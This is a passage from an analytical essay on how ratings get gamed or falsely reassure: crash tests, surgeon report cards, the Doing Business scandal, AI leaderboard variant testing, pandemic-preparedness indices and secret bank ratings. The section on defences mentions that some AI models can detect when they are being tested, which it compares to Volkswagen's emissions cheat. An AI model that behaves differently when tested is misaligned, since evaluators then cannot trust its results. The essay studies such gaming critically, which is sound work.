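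IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. By 2016, manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. On that side, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

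Some of the difference was unavoidable, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But results from an older test suggest that incentives explain much of it. In that test 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and countries that drive on the left test the opposite side. When IIHS ran it on the RAV4's passenger side, the car did well enough for a good rating, so manufacturers could evidently protect both front seats when both were tested.

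Nobody had cheated, and IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more vehicles quickly. Drivers were better protected as a result. But a buyer who took "good" to cover both front seats was mistaken, and might not have found out even by looking under the bumper cover. When engineers removed the covers, only two of the seven SUVs looked different on the two sides.

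IIHS responded by testing the passenger side too. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result on that test to win the institute's highest award, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reported. By March 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

Better test results could be a product of gaming, so IIHS also compared its driver-side ratings with deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. After adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and the characteristics of the driver, it found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The benefit is probably larger in the corner crashes that the test imitates, but the crash records don't identify those. The ratings therefore stayed useful even though manufacturers had designed cars to do well on the test. But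 drivers of acceptable-rated cars were already 11% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, so the last step up to good may have added very little protection. IIHS did not make the same check for passengers, because empty passenger seats complicate the statistics.

### Surgeons who turned away risky patients

In 1990 New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It started with hospitals and soon added individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Some surgeons treat sicker patients than others, so New York adjusted the figures:

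adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

A statistical model calculates the expected deaths from each patient's recorded age, illnesses and other risk factors. The adjustment fails if a surgeon can see a danger that the model does not include.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon has 190 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and ten frail ones, each with a 20% risk. The model predicts the ordinary patients' risk correctly but puts the frail patients' risk at 8%. On average 5.8 patients will die, but the model predicts 4.6. If the state average is 2.5%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 5.8 / 4.6 × 2.5 = 3.2%. The surgeon can lower it to 2.5% by refusing the ten frail patients, without operating any better. If those patients have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, on average three of them will die instead of two.

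In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The doctors had reasons to dislike the report cards, so their answers are only suggestive.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) followed elderly heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery. This avoided the selection problem, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on but have no control over who has a heart attack. The study used national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

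Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards came out, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were better matched with hospitals, but overall, treatment became more expensive and outcomes became worse, particularly for the sickest patients. They concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

Other studies are more favourable. Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. The share of New Yorkers who travelled to other states for the operation fell slightly, which suggests that surgeons were not turning many people away. In 2004 Cutler, Huckman and Landrum found that New York hospitals named for high death rates lost patients and later improved. Kolstad found in 2013 that surgeons in Pennsylvania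 improved mainly because they learned how they compared with their colleagues, and much less because they feared losing patients.

The studies disagree partly because they count different patients. Death rates among people who had surgery can fall because surgeons got better or because they chose healthier patients, and regression to the mean can make hospitals that began with very high death rates appear to improve. The study of all heart-attack patients avoids both problems, but it covers only the first few years. The report cards could have hurt some very sick patients early on and still made surgery safer in the long run.

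In 2006 New York removed part of the incentive to refuse patients. It stopped counting certain patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood, in its public reports on angioplasty, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. Bangalore and colleagues found in 2016 that such patients in New York then became more likely to receive the procedure, although they still received it less often than similar patients in other states. The change therefore seems to have partly worked, but the public can no longer see how well hospitals treat some of the patients in greatest danger.

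### Reforms on paper and changed data

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company, not by danger. Its history still shows how governments can game a ranking and how a rater's own staff can corrupt one.

The ranking did influence governments. *The Power of Ranking* (Kelley, Simmons and Doshi, 2016) examined 110 countries for which the Bank had published data since 2001, several years before it began to rank them. After the ranking began, the cost, time and other requirements for starting a business fell somewhat faster than before. The change was statistically significant for all four measures in the study if 2006 is treated as the first year of ranking, and for three of the four if 2005 is. A second method clearly confirmed the result for cost but not for the number of days or procedures. The Bank ranked all these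 countries at about the same time, so there was no unranked group to compare them with.

More than 50 governments set up committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Kelley and colleagues found that these countries made 2.7 reforms on average, compared with fewer than 0.5 elsewhere, and climbed about 20 places more. They also seemed to gain more places per reform, though this difference could be due to chance. The committees may have chosen the most useful reforms, or they may have learned from the Bank which ones would count most, but the ranks alone are not enough to tell which.

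The Bank mostly asked local lawyers and other experts how the rules would apply to an imaginary standard company in a country's largest city. A government could therefore raise its score by shortening an official procedure, even if real companies still waited months or paid a bribe. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the Bank's figures with what companies had reported in surveys and found little relation between the two. Kelley told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that several countries had deliberately gamed the index, and said Georgia came to mind.

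Consultancies also sold governments advice on how to move up the ranking, and the Bank itself charged some governments for advice on reform while it was ranking them. A good adviser may help a government pass useful laws, but an adviser whose client wants a higher rank has little reason to recommend a reform that earns no points.

The Bank discontinued Doing Business in September 2021 because its own staff had altered the data. It had suspended publication in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. The changes put China 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied having done anything improper.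 Staff had also altered data on Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan for the 2020 edition.

In 2024 the Bank launched a replacement, Business Ready, which initially covered 50 economies. It scores laws separately from how well they work in practice, surveys companies as well as experts, and gives no overall rank. These scores should be harder to raise with reforms that exist only on paper, but it is too early to know whether governments will find other ways to raise them. Without an overall rank, governments may also care less about their scores. Steve Hanke of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, warned that Doing Business would be useless as a policy tool without its ranks (cited by Kelley and colleagues).

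### AI companies that published only their best result

An actor can also game a ranking by taking the test many times and publishing only the best result. The clearest case comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, which ranks AI models by capability. A user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

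P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of ten points about 51%.

Luck affects every score because the number of votes is limited. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and one based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. That is a gain of about 13 points with 3,000 votes per copy, or 22 points with 1,000.

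Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing many variants of their models on Arena under anonymous names and did not have to publish all the scores. They combined records of two million comparisons of 243 models. Google tested ten private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena.

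They also tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of this noise. Arena also said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

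Arena's strongest objection concerned the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 or so that the simple calculation above would give for 50 identical copies.

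*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a larger gain, between 32 and 56 points for the best of 27 variants, using a sample of 4,676 Arena comparisons. The live leaderboard has more votes per model than this sample, so the gain there is probably smaller. Luck alone therefore seems to add tens of points at most, which can still affect a model's rank where four other models fall within a 17-point gap.

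Companies can gain much more by fitting a model to the voters' taste. The Llama 4 model that reached second place on Arena in April 2025 was not the one Meta released. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Making answers more pleasant is an improvement if users want pleasant answers, but people who downloaded Llama 4 did not get the model with the high score.

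Arena has since tightened its rules. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) said that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would treat the published score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) classed every score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model had collected enough new ones. A company that wants a score published before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model if this is false.

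New votes largely correct for luck, because a lucky variant is unlikely to be equally lucky again. The rule on identical models deals with what Meta did. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but companies are still allowed to test many variants without publishing the results. A company can therefore find out which variant voters like best and release that one, even if another is more accurate.

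Arena has commercial reasons not to be too strict, because it ranks companies that pay it. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026 it was selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). This does not show that Arena favours its customers.

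Outsiders cannot correct for private testing because they don't know how many variants a company tried or how similar these were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden attempts a company could make before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing. On another public leaderboard, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically convincing even assuming no private testing.

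A leader's score tends to be too high even when nobody games the ranking, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that in seven of the 13 cases it examined where a new model took the lead, the lead was smaller than the estimated effect of this luck. Keeping the test questions secret does not reduce the effect, because the luck comes from the limited size of the test.

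*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple defence against duplicate models. Each company would have to rank its own models before the vote. If the votes then put some of them in a different order, those models would all get the lowest score among them. A company with two identical copies would have to place one above the other. If the lower-ranked copy scored higher by chance, both would get the lower score, so the extra copy would bring almost no advantage. The method worked in simulations based on Arena data, but it only covers models that a company submits for public ranking, not variants that it tests in private and withdraws.

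This form of gaming may soon matter for safety as well as capability. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI systems depart from human values in real use. A developer that could test many variants and publish only the best result could look safer by luck.

### Defences against gaming and what they cost

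A rater can make gaming harder by keeping actors uncertain about the test. IIHS tests roof strength on a randomly chosen side of the car, which gives manufacturers a reason to reinforce both, as Mays explained on Cars.com. A manufacturer that reinforced only one side would have an even chance of a bad result. Random choice adds almost no work for IIHS, which still tests only one side. But the rater needs access to the real product without the maker's help. IIHS can get a car from a dealer, while a rater of governments usually has to ask permission to inspect a prison or a laboratory.

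An unannounced test is also useless if the product can detect it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Testing under normal conditions solves part of this problem, but it costs more than laboratory testing and makes results harder to compare because journeys vary.

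A rater can go further and keep its criteria secret, as the American workplace regulator OSHA did with its threshold for press releases. But then an honest actor cannot find out what it needs to improve, and nobody outside the rater can check whether it applied the criteria fairly.

Outcome data, such as deaths in real crashes, are harder to manipulate than test results, but they arrive late. IIHS introduced its corner test in 2012 and published the evidence on drivers' deaths in 2023. Outcome data also require many cases, which rules them out for mass killings and other rare disasters. Actors can game even death rates if they can choose who is counted, as the example of the surgeons shows. It is safest to measure outcomes for a group the actor did not select, such as everyone in a region who has a heart attack, though an individual surgeon cannot fairly be blamed for everything that happens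 to such a group.

Rotating the tests prevents actors from preparing for just one narrow task. A rater might draw ten questions each year from a secret pool of a hundred, so that a company would have to prepare for all of them. Writing the pool is expensive, and the questions become less useful as they leak. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a company may score better one year only because the questions were easier. The rater can repeat a few questions every year to measure this, but those are the easiest to prepare for.

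An audit compares what an actor reported with the facts, for example by checking a hospital's figures against patients' medical records. Auditors don't need to check everything. If they catch one false report in ten, cheaters lose on average as long as the penalty is more than ten times the gain. A small non-governmental rater may be unable to impose any penalty except a worse grade, and may not be allowed to see the records. Audits also work better against fraud than against gaming. The records of a surgeon who turned away frail patients are accurate, so an auditor would have to look for the patients who never had the operation.

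The rater's own work needs checking too. Auditors who checked only the information that governments sent to Doing Business would have missed the changes that Bank staff made afterwards. Outsiders can find such changes if the rater publishes its raw data, its formula and a record of every correction, and asks someone it does not employ to recalculate the scores. But publishing the whole formula also shows every actor which points are easiest to gain.

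## False reassurance of actors rated safer

A good score may falsely reassure people, which can do harm even if the score leaves the actor's risk unchanged. The actor may relax, as when a hospital that tops a safety table puts off replacing its old equipment. Its public may stop demanding improvements, or outsiders who are supposed to watch for danger may look elsewhere.

People can often reasonably relax when they see a good safety rating. For example, someone who buys a car with good crash-test results can worry a little less about crashes. To show that a rating gave false reassurance, a researcher has to find a danger that the rating did not rule out and show that people took less care than they would have without the rating. The second step is harder because many people are complacent before they see any rating.

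### Why someone always comes first

A relative ranking can falsely reassure people because some actor comes first even if all of them are unsafe. Suppose a region has three dams, which overflow on average once every 10, 20 and 50 years respectively. A ranking would correctly rate the third dam safest, but a family that lives below it for 30 years has a 45% chance of seeing it overflow. All three dams would fail an absolute standard, such as a rule that every dam must withstand a flood that comes on average once every 1,000 years.

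To set an absolute standard, a rater has to decide how much safety is enough. Engineers can decide this for a dam far more easily than anyone can for a pandemic or advanced AI. But a rough absolute grade can still prevent some misunderstanding. When the best-rated AI developer gets only a C+, readers can see that it falls short, which a ranking alone would not show.

### The country rated best prepared for a pandemic

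In October 2019 the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) stated the main finding in absolute terms: no country was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2 out of 100.

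*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports that the United States came first on the index with 83.5 points, against an average of 51.9 for high-income countries. Countries with at least 66.7 points were labelled "most prepared". The label sounds like a comparison, although the threshold was fixed, and readers can easily take it to mean "prepared".

On 26 February 2020, President Trump read out the top of the list at a press briefing on the coronavirus. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House transcript (2020). A reporter then asked whether he agreed with the government's disease experts that the virus would inevitably spread in the United States. Trump replied that he didn't think it was inevitable, that the country was "totally prepared" whatever happened, and that the study proved the country had the best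 people. He didn't mention either time that the same study had found no country fully prepared.

A month later, The Washington Times (2020) told readers not to doubt that America was ready, citing the country's first-place ranking as evidence. It also quoted a columnist who had used the ranking to rebut claims that the Trump administration had left the country ill-prepared.

Politicians and commentators clearly used the ranking to reassure the public, but it is much harder to show that the government did less because of it. At the same briefing, the health secretary and a senior official from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they expected more cases and urged businesses, schools and families to prepare. The administration had already asked Congress for $2.5 billion, though some Democrats wanted $8.5 billion. Trump also cited his early travel restrictions as a reason for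 confidence, so he might have sounded just as confident without the index.

The index also cannot have caused gaps that had developed over years in plans and stockpiles, because it came out about two months before doctors identified the first cluster of cases in Wuhan.

The same is true of Britain, which the index ranked second. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the official pandemic inquiry's first report, found that in 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, a statement by its chair, calls this belief "dangerously mistaken". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the country had planned mainly for influenza. Hallett also criticised ministers for not challenging their advisers enough, and the advisers for groupthink. This complacency predated the index, but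 ranking a country second in the world could make doubters easier to overrule.

There is only weak evidence that a good rating makes the rated actor itself less careful. In Sharkey and Bromley's study of toxic emissions, companies with good environmental ratings tended to cut their emissions less than those with poor ratings. Complacency could explain this, but clean companies also have less left to cut.

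### Did the index measure preparedness?

Some of the reassurance was justified if countries with high scores coped better with COVID-19, but the first studies suggested that they did not. The 2020 study that reported the American score found no correlation between countries' scores and how fast they detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

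*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that the index failed most published tests and that several studies found higher death rates in countries with higher scores. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) notes that Jamaica and Fiji ranked among the least prepared countries but had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020. The index did not cover Taiwan and Hong Kong, which were among the most successful at that point.

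But official death counts are a poor test, because a well-prepared country also counts its dead better. Suppose COVID-19 killed 1,000 people per million in each of two countries, but one recorded 90% of these deaths and the other 30%. The first would appear to have three times the death rate of the second. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus was far more dangerous to old people.

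*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both problems and for differences in national income. It compared death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Deaths counted | Change in death rate for each 10% increase in the index | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
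| Adjusted for missing records | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

After both corrections, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths, but the result was barely distinguishable from chance. The relationship was stronger at 100 days, when the death rate was 16% lower for each 10% increase in score. The corrections rely on estimates of unrecorded deaths, which adds some uncertainty.

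The result also depends on the date of the test. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared scores with death rates in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Many early studies may have measured only which countries the virus reached first. But Goldschmidt's sample was small, and differences in wealth could explain part of the later result.

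In a 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the index's own experts replied to their critics. According to the GHS Index's summary, they acknowledged that the index had not anticipated an inadequate response by high-scoring countries such as the United States. They suggested that this might be explained by a few key factors on which the country had scored badly, despite scoring well in most categories.

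An average can hide such weaknesses. Five scores of 95 and one of 25 average 83, almost exactly the American total. If the low score is for access to medical care, sick people may stay away from doctors, and excellent laboratories will then be of limited use because they receive few samples. A rater could reduce this problem by publishing the lowest score next to the average, or by withholding its top label from any country with a very low score in any category.

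The second edition of the index, published in December 2021, had 171 questions instead of 140 and gave more attention to political and social conditions. The United States came first again, with 75.9 points against an average of 38.9 for all countries, although it got the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. The revision therefore made some weaknesses easier to find, but the United States kept the top rank that politicians had quoted.

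The index probably did measure something useful about the average country, but that is not enough to justify confidence in the country at the top. The top score is more likely than others to be too high by chance, as with the leading AI models on Arena, and an epidemic can spread because of a single weakness that hardly affects the total.

### How a good rank affects public opinion

Cavari, Efrat and Yair (2024), in *Do international rankings affect public opinion?*, tested whether a good rank makes citizens complacent. They surveyed 4,016 Israelis in August 2022 and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick the analysis with the most striking result.

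Each respondent read a short text about a fictitious annual ranking of 180 countries on either human rights or the environment. The text attributed the ranking to the US government, the OECD or a non-governmental organisation, and gave Israel's rank as either 14th or 78th. The researchers assigned the resulting 12 versions at random. Respondents then said how far they agreed that the state of human rights or the environment in Israel was good, that the government should do more to improve it, and that they would sign a petition demanding this. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

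| Effect of reading "14th" instead of "78th" | Both subjects | Environment | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel is doing well | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| The government should do more | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Would sign a petition | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

All of these effects were statistically significant except the last two for human rights. The five possible answers were 0.25 apart, so a change of 0.09 is equivalent to about one person in three moving up by one answer, for example from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". A change of 0.03 is equivalent to about one in eight changing their answer by one step. The good rank therefore improved people's opinion of their country much more than it weakened their demands. Respondents still strongly supported more action on the environment, with an average of 0.78.

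These figures compare a high rank with a lower one, so they do not show which of the two changed people's minds. No group in the experiment read about a ranking without a number, so Cavari and colleagues compared the answers with how satisfied the same people had said they were before reading the text. For the environment, opinions rose by 0.09 among those who read "14th" and hardly changed among those who read "78th". For human rights, they rose by 0.11 among those who read the high rank and 0.06 among those who read the low one. People apparently accepted the praise and dismissed the criticism. On human rights, the criticism may even have made them more favourable, as the Tier 3 grade seems to have done with some Israelis.

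This comparison has two weaknesses. The earlier question asked about satisfaction, while the later one asked whether the situation was good, and people may answer those differently. Also, 78th out of 180 is in the better half of the list, so some respondents may have dismissed it because they saw nothing to worry about. A rank of 170th might have alarmed them.

Participants also weren't asked about government action or petitions beforehand. Reading "78th" may have made people slightly keener on reform, in which case reading "14th" increased complacency less than the table suggests. Cavari and colleagues think the high rank explains the results, which is plausible because the lower rank had little effect on people's opinion of their country.

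The source of the ranking made no clear difference, although Israelis generally trust the United States more than international bodies. People may check a source's credentials more carefully when it criticizes than when it praises. If so, a rater with little authority could reassure the public even if its criticism could never shame anyone into reform.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that a high rank makes citizens more satisfied, at least for a few minutes and in one country. It is weaker evidence that they then demand less, and it did not test whether a government takes advantage of this.

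### Mortgage securities with the top credit rating

The financial crisis of 2008 provides much stronger evidence that outsiders may stop checking for themselves. In the years before it, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided these claims into slices, and the lowest slices took the first losses. Rating agencies gave most of the top slices AAA, the same grade as the safest governments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities given that grade that year, 83% were later downgraded.

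The grades depended on how likely many borrowers were to default at once. Suppose a bundle contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that house prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling across the country, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default if they fall and a 2% chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the top slice now has about a one-in-ten chance of losing money. An investor who knew only the average default rate could not tell the two bundles apart.

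Many investors looked no further than the grade. In 2009 the economist Manuel Adelino examined whether the interest rates investors demanded when they bought such securities predicted which ones would later do badly. The rates predicted this for lower-rated securities, so their buyers evidently knew something the ratings left out. The rates had no such predictive value among AAA securities, so it seems that buyers of the supposedly safest securities relied on the rating agencies to do the checking.

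Some of these buyers had reasons to use the ratings even if they doubted them. Regulators let banks hold less capital against AAA securities, and many funds had rules that required them to buy highly rated assets. The banks that issued the securities paid the agencies' fees, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously.

The AAA credit rating was an absolute grade rather than a place in a ranking, so every security could earn it, and far too many did. An absolute standard protects people only if the rater can measure the danger well enough to apply it.

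### What a low rank means when mass killings are rare

People can also misread a low place on a list of atrocity risks. The estimates in the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 list add up to about 2.7 new mass killings in two years. If two-thirds of these begin in the top 30 countries, as in the project's tests on past data, then about 0.9 will begin in the other 138. Each of those countries has an average risk of only about 0.65%, compared with 6% in the top 30. But the chance that at least one of the 138 will have a new mass killing is

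1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%

It is reasonable to expect that any given country outside the top 30 will be spared, but not that all of them will be.

Burkina Faso ranked 55th in the assessment current in early 2020. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2020) reported that civilian deaths there had risen from 177 in 2018 to 1,322 in 2019 as Islamist groups, soldiers and a militia attacked villagers. It concluded that no new mass killing had begun anywhere in 2019, because no single perpetrator in Burkina Faso had killed more than 1,000 civilians. In 2024 the project decided that Islamist groups had been carrying out a mass killing there since 2019. Its first judgement was not necessarily careless, because under the rule it described in 2017, a mass killing is dated from the first year with at least 100 deaths, even if the total reaches 1,000 only later.

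After the belated decision, Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in the 2024–25 ranking, mainly because the data now included this mass killing and the country had begun to ban some political parties. Past mass killings raise a country's estimated risk, so a country can look safer than it is if nobody has yet counted the deaths there.

A new leader can also make a ranking out of date within months. According to the Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2017), Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines on 30 June 2016, after promising to wipe out drug dealers and users. By the end of December, police had reported 2,363 deaths in their operations, and vigilantes had allegedly killed about 4,500 more. A forecast based on the previous year's data could not reflect Duterte's election.

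A low rank also does not mean that a country is peaceful or safe for aid workers. Haiti fell from 59th to 96th in the 2024–25 list, although gangs killed at least 115 people in a single attack in October 2024. The Early Warning Project counts killings as mass killing only if they systematically target a specific group of civilians, and it explained that Haiti's armed groups had not done this.

Governments with few analysts still have good reason to start at the top of the list. Thirty countries chosen at random would include about 18% of new mass killings, whereas the top 30 include about two-thirds. The project advises officials to reserve expensive in-depth studies for countries with relatively high estimates, but also to look again at any country whose rank surprises experts. An agency could do both by spending most of its budget on the top 30 and keeping some for countries where violence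 is rising quickly, whatever their rank.

In Burkina Faso, the low rank does not seem to have stopped people from noticing the violence. The Early Warning Project's *Survey Results* put the country first for 2020, after members of the public and invited experts had compared countries in pairs. The International Crisis Group and others also had it on their watch lists. A year earlier, the same survey had ranked Burkina Faso only 57th, so human judges had not foreseen the killing any better than the model. Cases like this show that mass killings can begin in countries outside the top 30, but they are not evidence that diplomats or aid agencies neglected those countries because of their rank.

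## Keeping a ranking confidential, or publishing only part of it

A rater that fears these side effects can keep the names to itself or tell only the people who need to know. Bank supervisors have done this for decades, because a depositor who reads that a bank is in trouble can withdraw money the same day.

### Secret grades for American banks

US supervisors examine every bank and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The law forbids a bank to reveal its own rating, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, reminded banks of this when insurers began to ask for ratings before covering banks' directors. *Bulletin 2019-15* (2019) from the OCC, which regulates national banks, warns that unauthorised disclosure may bring criminal penalties. Until 1997, supervisors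 did not tell banks their own ratings, according to Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*.

An opinion piece in The Hill explains why supervisors decided against publishing bank ratings, although they knew that doing so would put pressure on weak banks. Ratings depend on judgement and can be wrong. If a low rating could ruin a bank, examiners might give banks, especially large ones, better ratings than they believed the banks deserved. Publishing every rating might also destroy confidence in banks generally. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* adds that releasing the results of routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

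Every quarter the FDIC publishes the number of "problem banks", those rated 4 or 5, and their combined assets, but not their names. As Brookings points out, this hides small banks much better than large ones. When the problem banks' assets totaled $49 billion, each of the ten largest American banks had more than $300 billion, so adding any of them would have been obvious from the total. The only bank with between $80 billion and $90 billion would also have been hard to hide.

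Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to find supervisors' mistakes. At the end of 2022, problem banks together had less than $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed the following March, had more than $200 billion, so it could not have been on the list. Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day without having seen any official rating, which shows that keeping ratings secret does not always prevent runs.

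American Banker's *The FDIC's badly inaccurate problem bank list should be shut down* also criticizes the list because a big bank spent more than four quarters on it in 2021 and 2022 and did not fail. This criticism is weaker, because supervisors put banks on the list to save them.

Brookings argues for publishing every bank's overall rating, so that investors know what the government knows and supervisors have to defend their judgements. It cites research showing that supervision did not become less effective after banks began to learn their own ratings, and a Boston Federal Reserve study which found that better disclosure by troubled American banks during an earlier crisis was not destabilising. The first finding is weak evidence about publication, because telling only the bank its rating gives depositors no new reason to withdraw their money. The second is more relevant, but it concerned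 formal enforcement actions, not a grade for every bank.

Secrecy also creates a market for substitutes. According to American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*, a private firm sold simulated CAMELS ratings. One user was the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, which could not see the real ratings.

### The IMF's early warning exercise

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the new Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to warn them about unlikely but very damaging events. Officials from the two bodies present their findings to finance ministers and central bank governors twice a year. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) gives two reasons for keeping the findings confidential: people speak more frankly, and nobody can confuse an unlikely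 scenario with the IMF's main forecast. The IMF has, however, published its methods.

*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014), a paper for the IMF's evaluation office, describes strict secrecy. Each country or group of countries with a seat on the committee can send only two people, though about 80 people still attend. Nobody takes formal minutes, and the IMF does not circulate its presentation afterwards. Even so, some senior policymakers were uncomfortable discussing risks, and some became defensive.

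The IMF separately rates the vulnerability of individual countries. Only its managers and staff see the full results, though a department may tell a country its own rating. In the summer of 2013, staff rated 145 countries and compared their ratings with those of statistical models. The two agreed in two-thirds of cases. In the rest, the staff's rating was higher as often as it was lower. If staff had been softening their ratings to please governments, most of the differences should have been in one direction. This is a small piece of evidence that raters can be candid when their ratings are confidential, though there is no comparison with ratings that the same staff knew the IMF would publish.

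### Secret lists of countries at risk of atrocities

In an article on the Early Warning Project, Quartz noted that governments usually have their own private lists, and gave the CIA's Political Instability Task Force as an example. The models that Valentino worked on for the State Department were also for official use.

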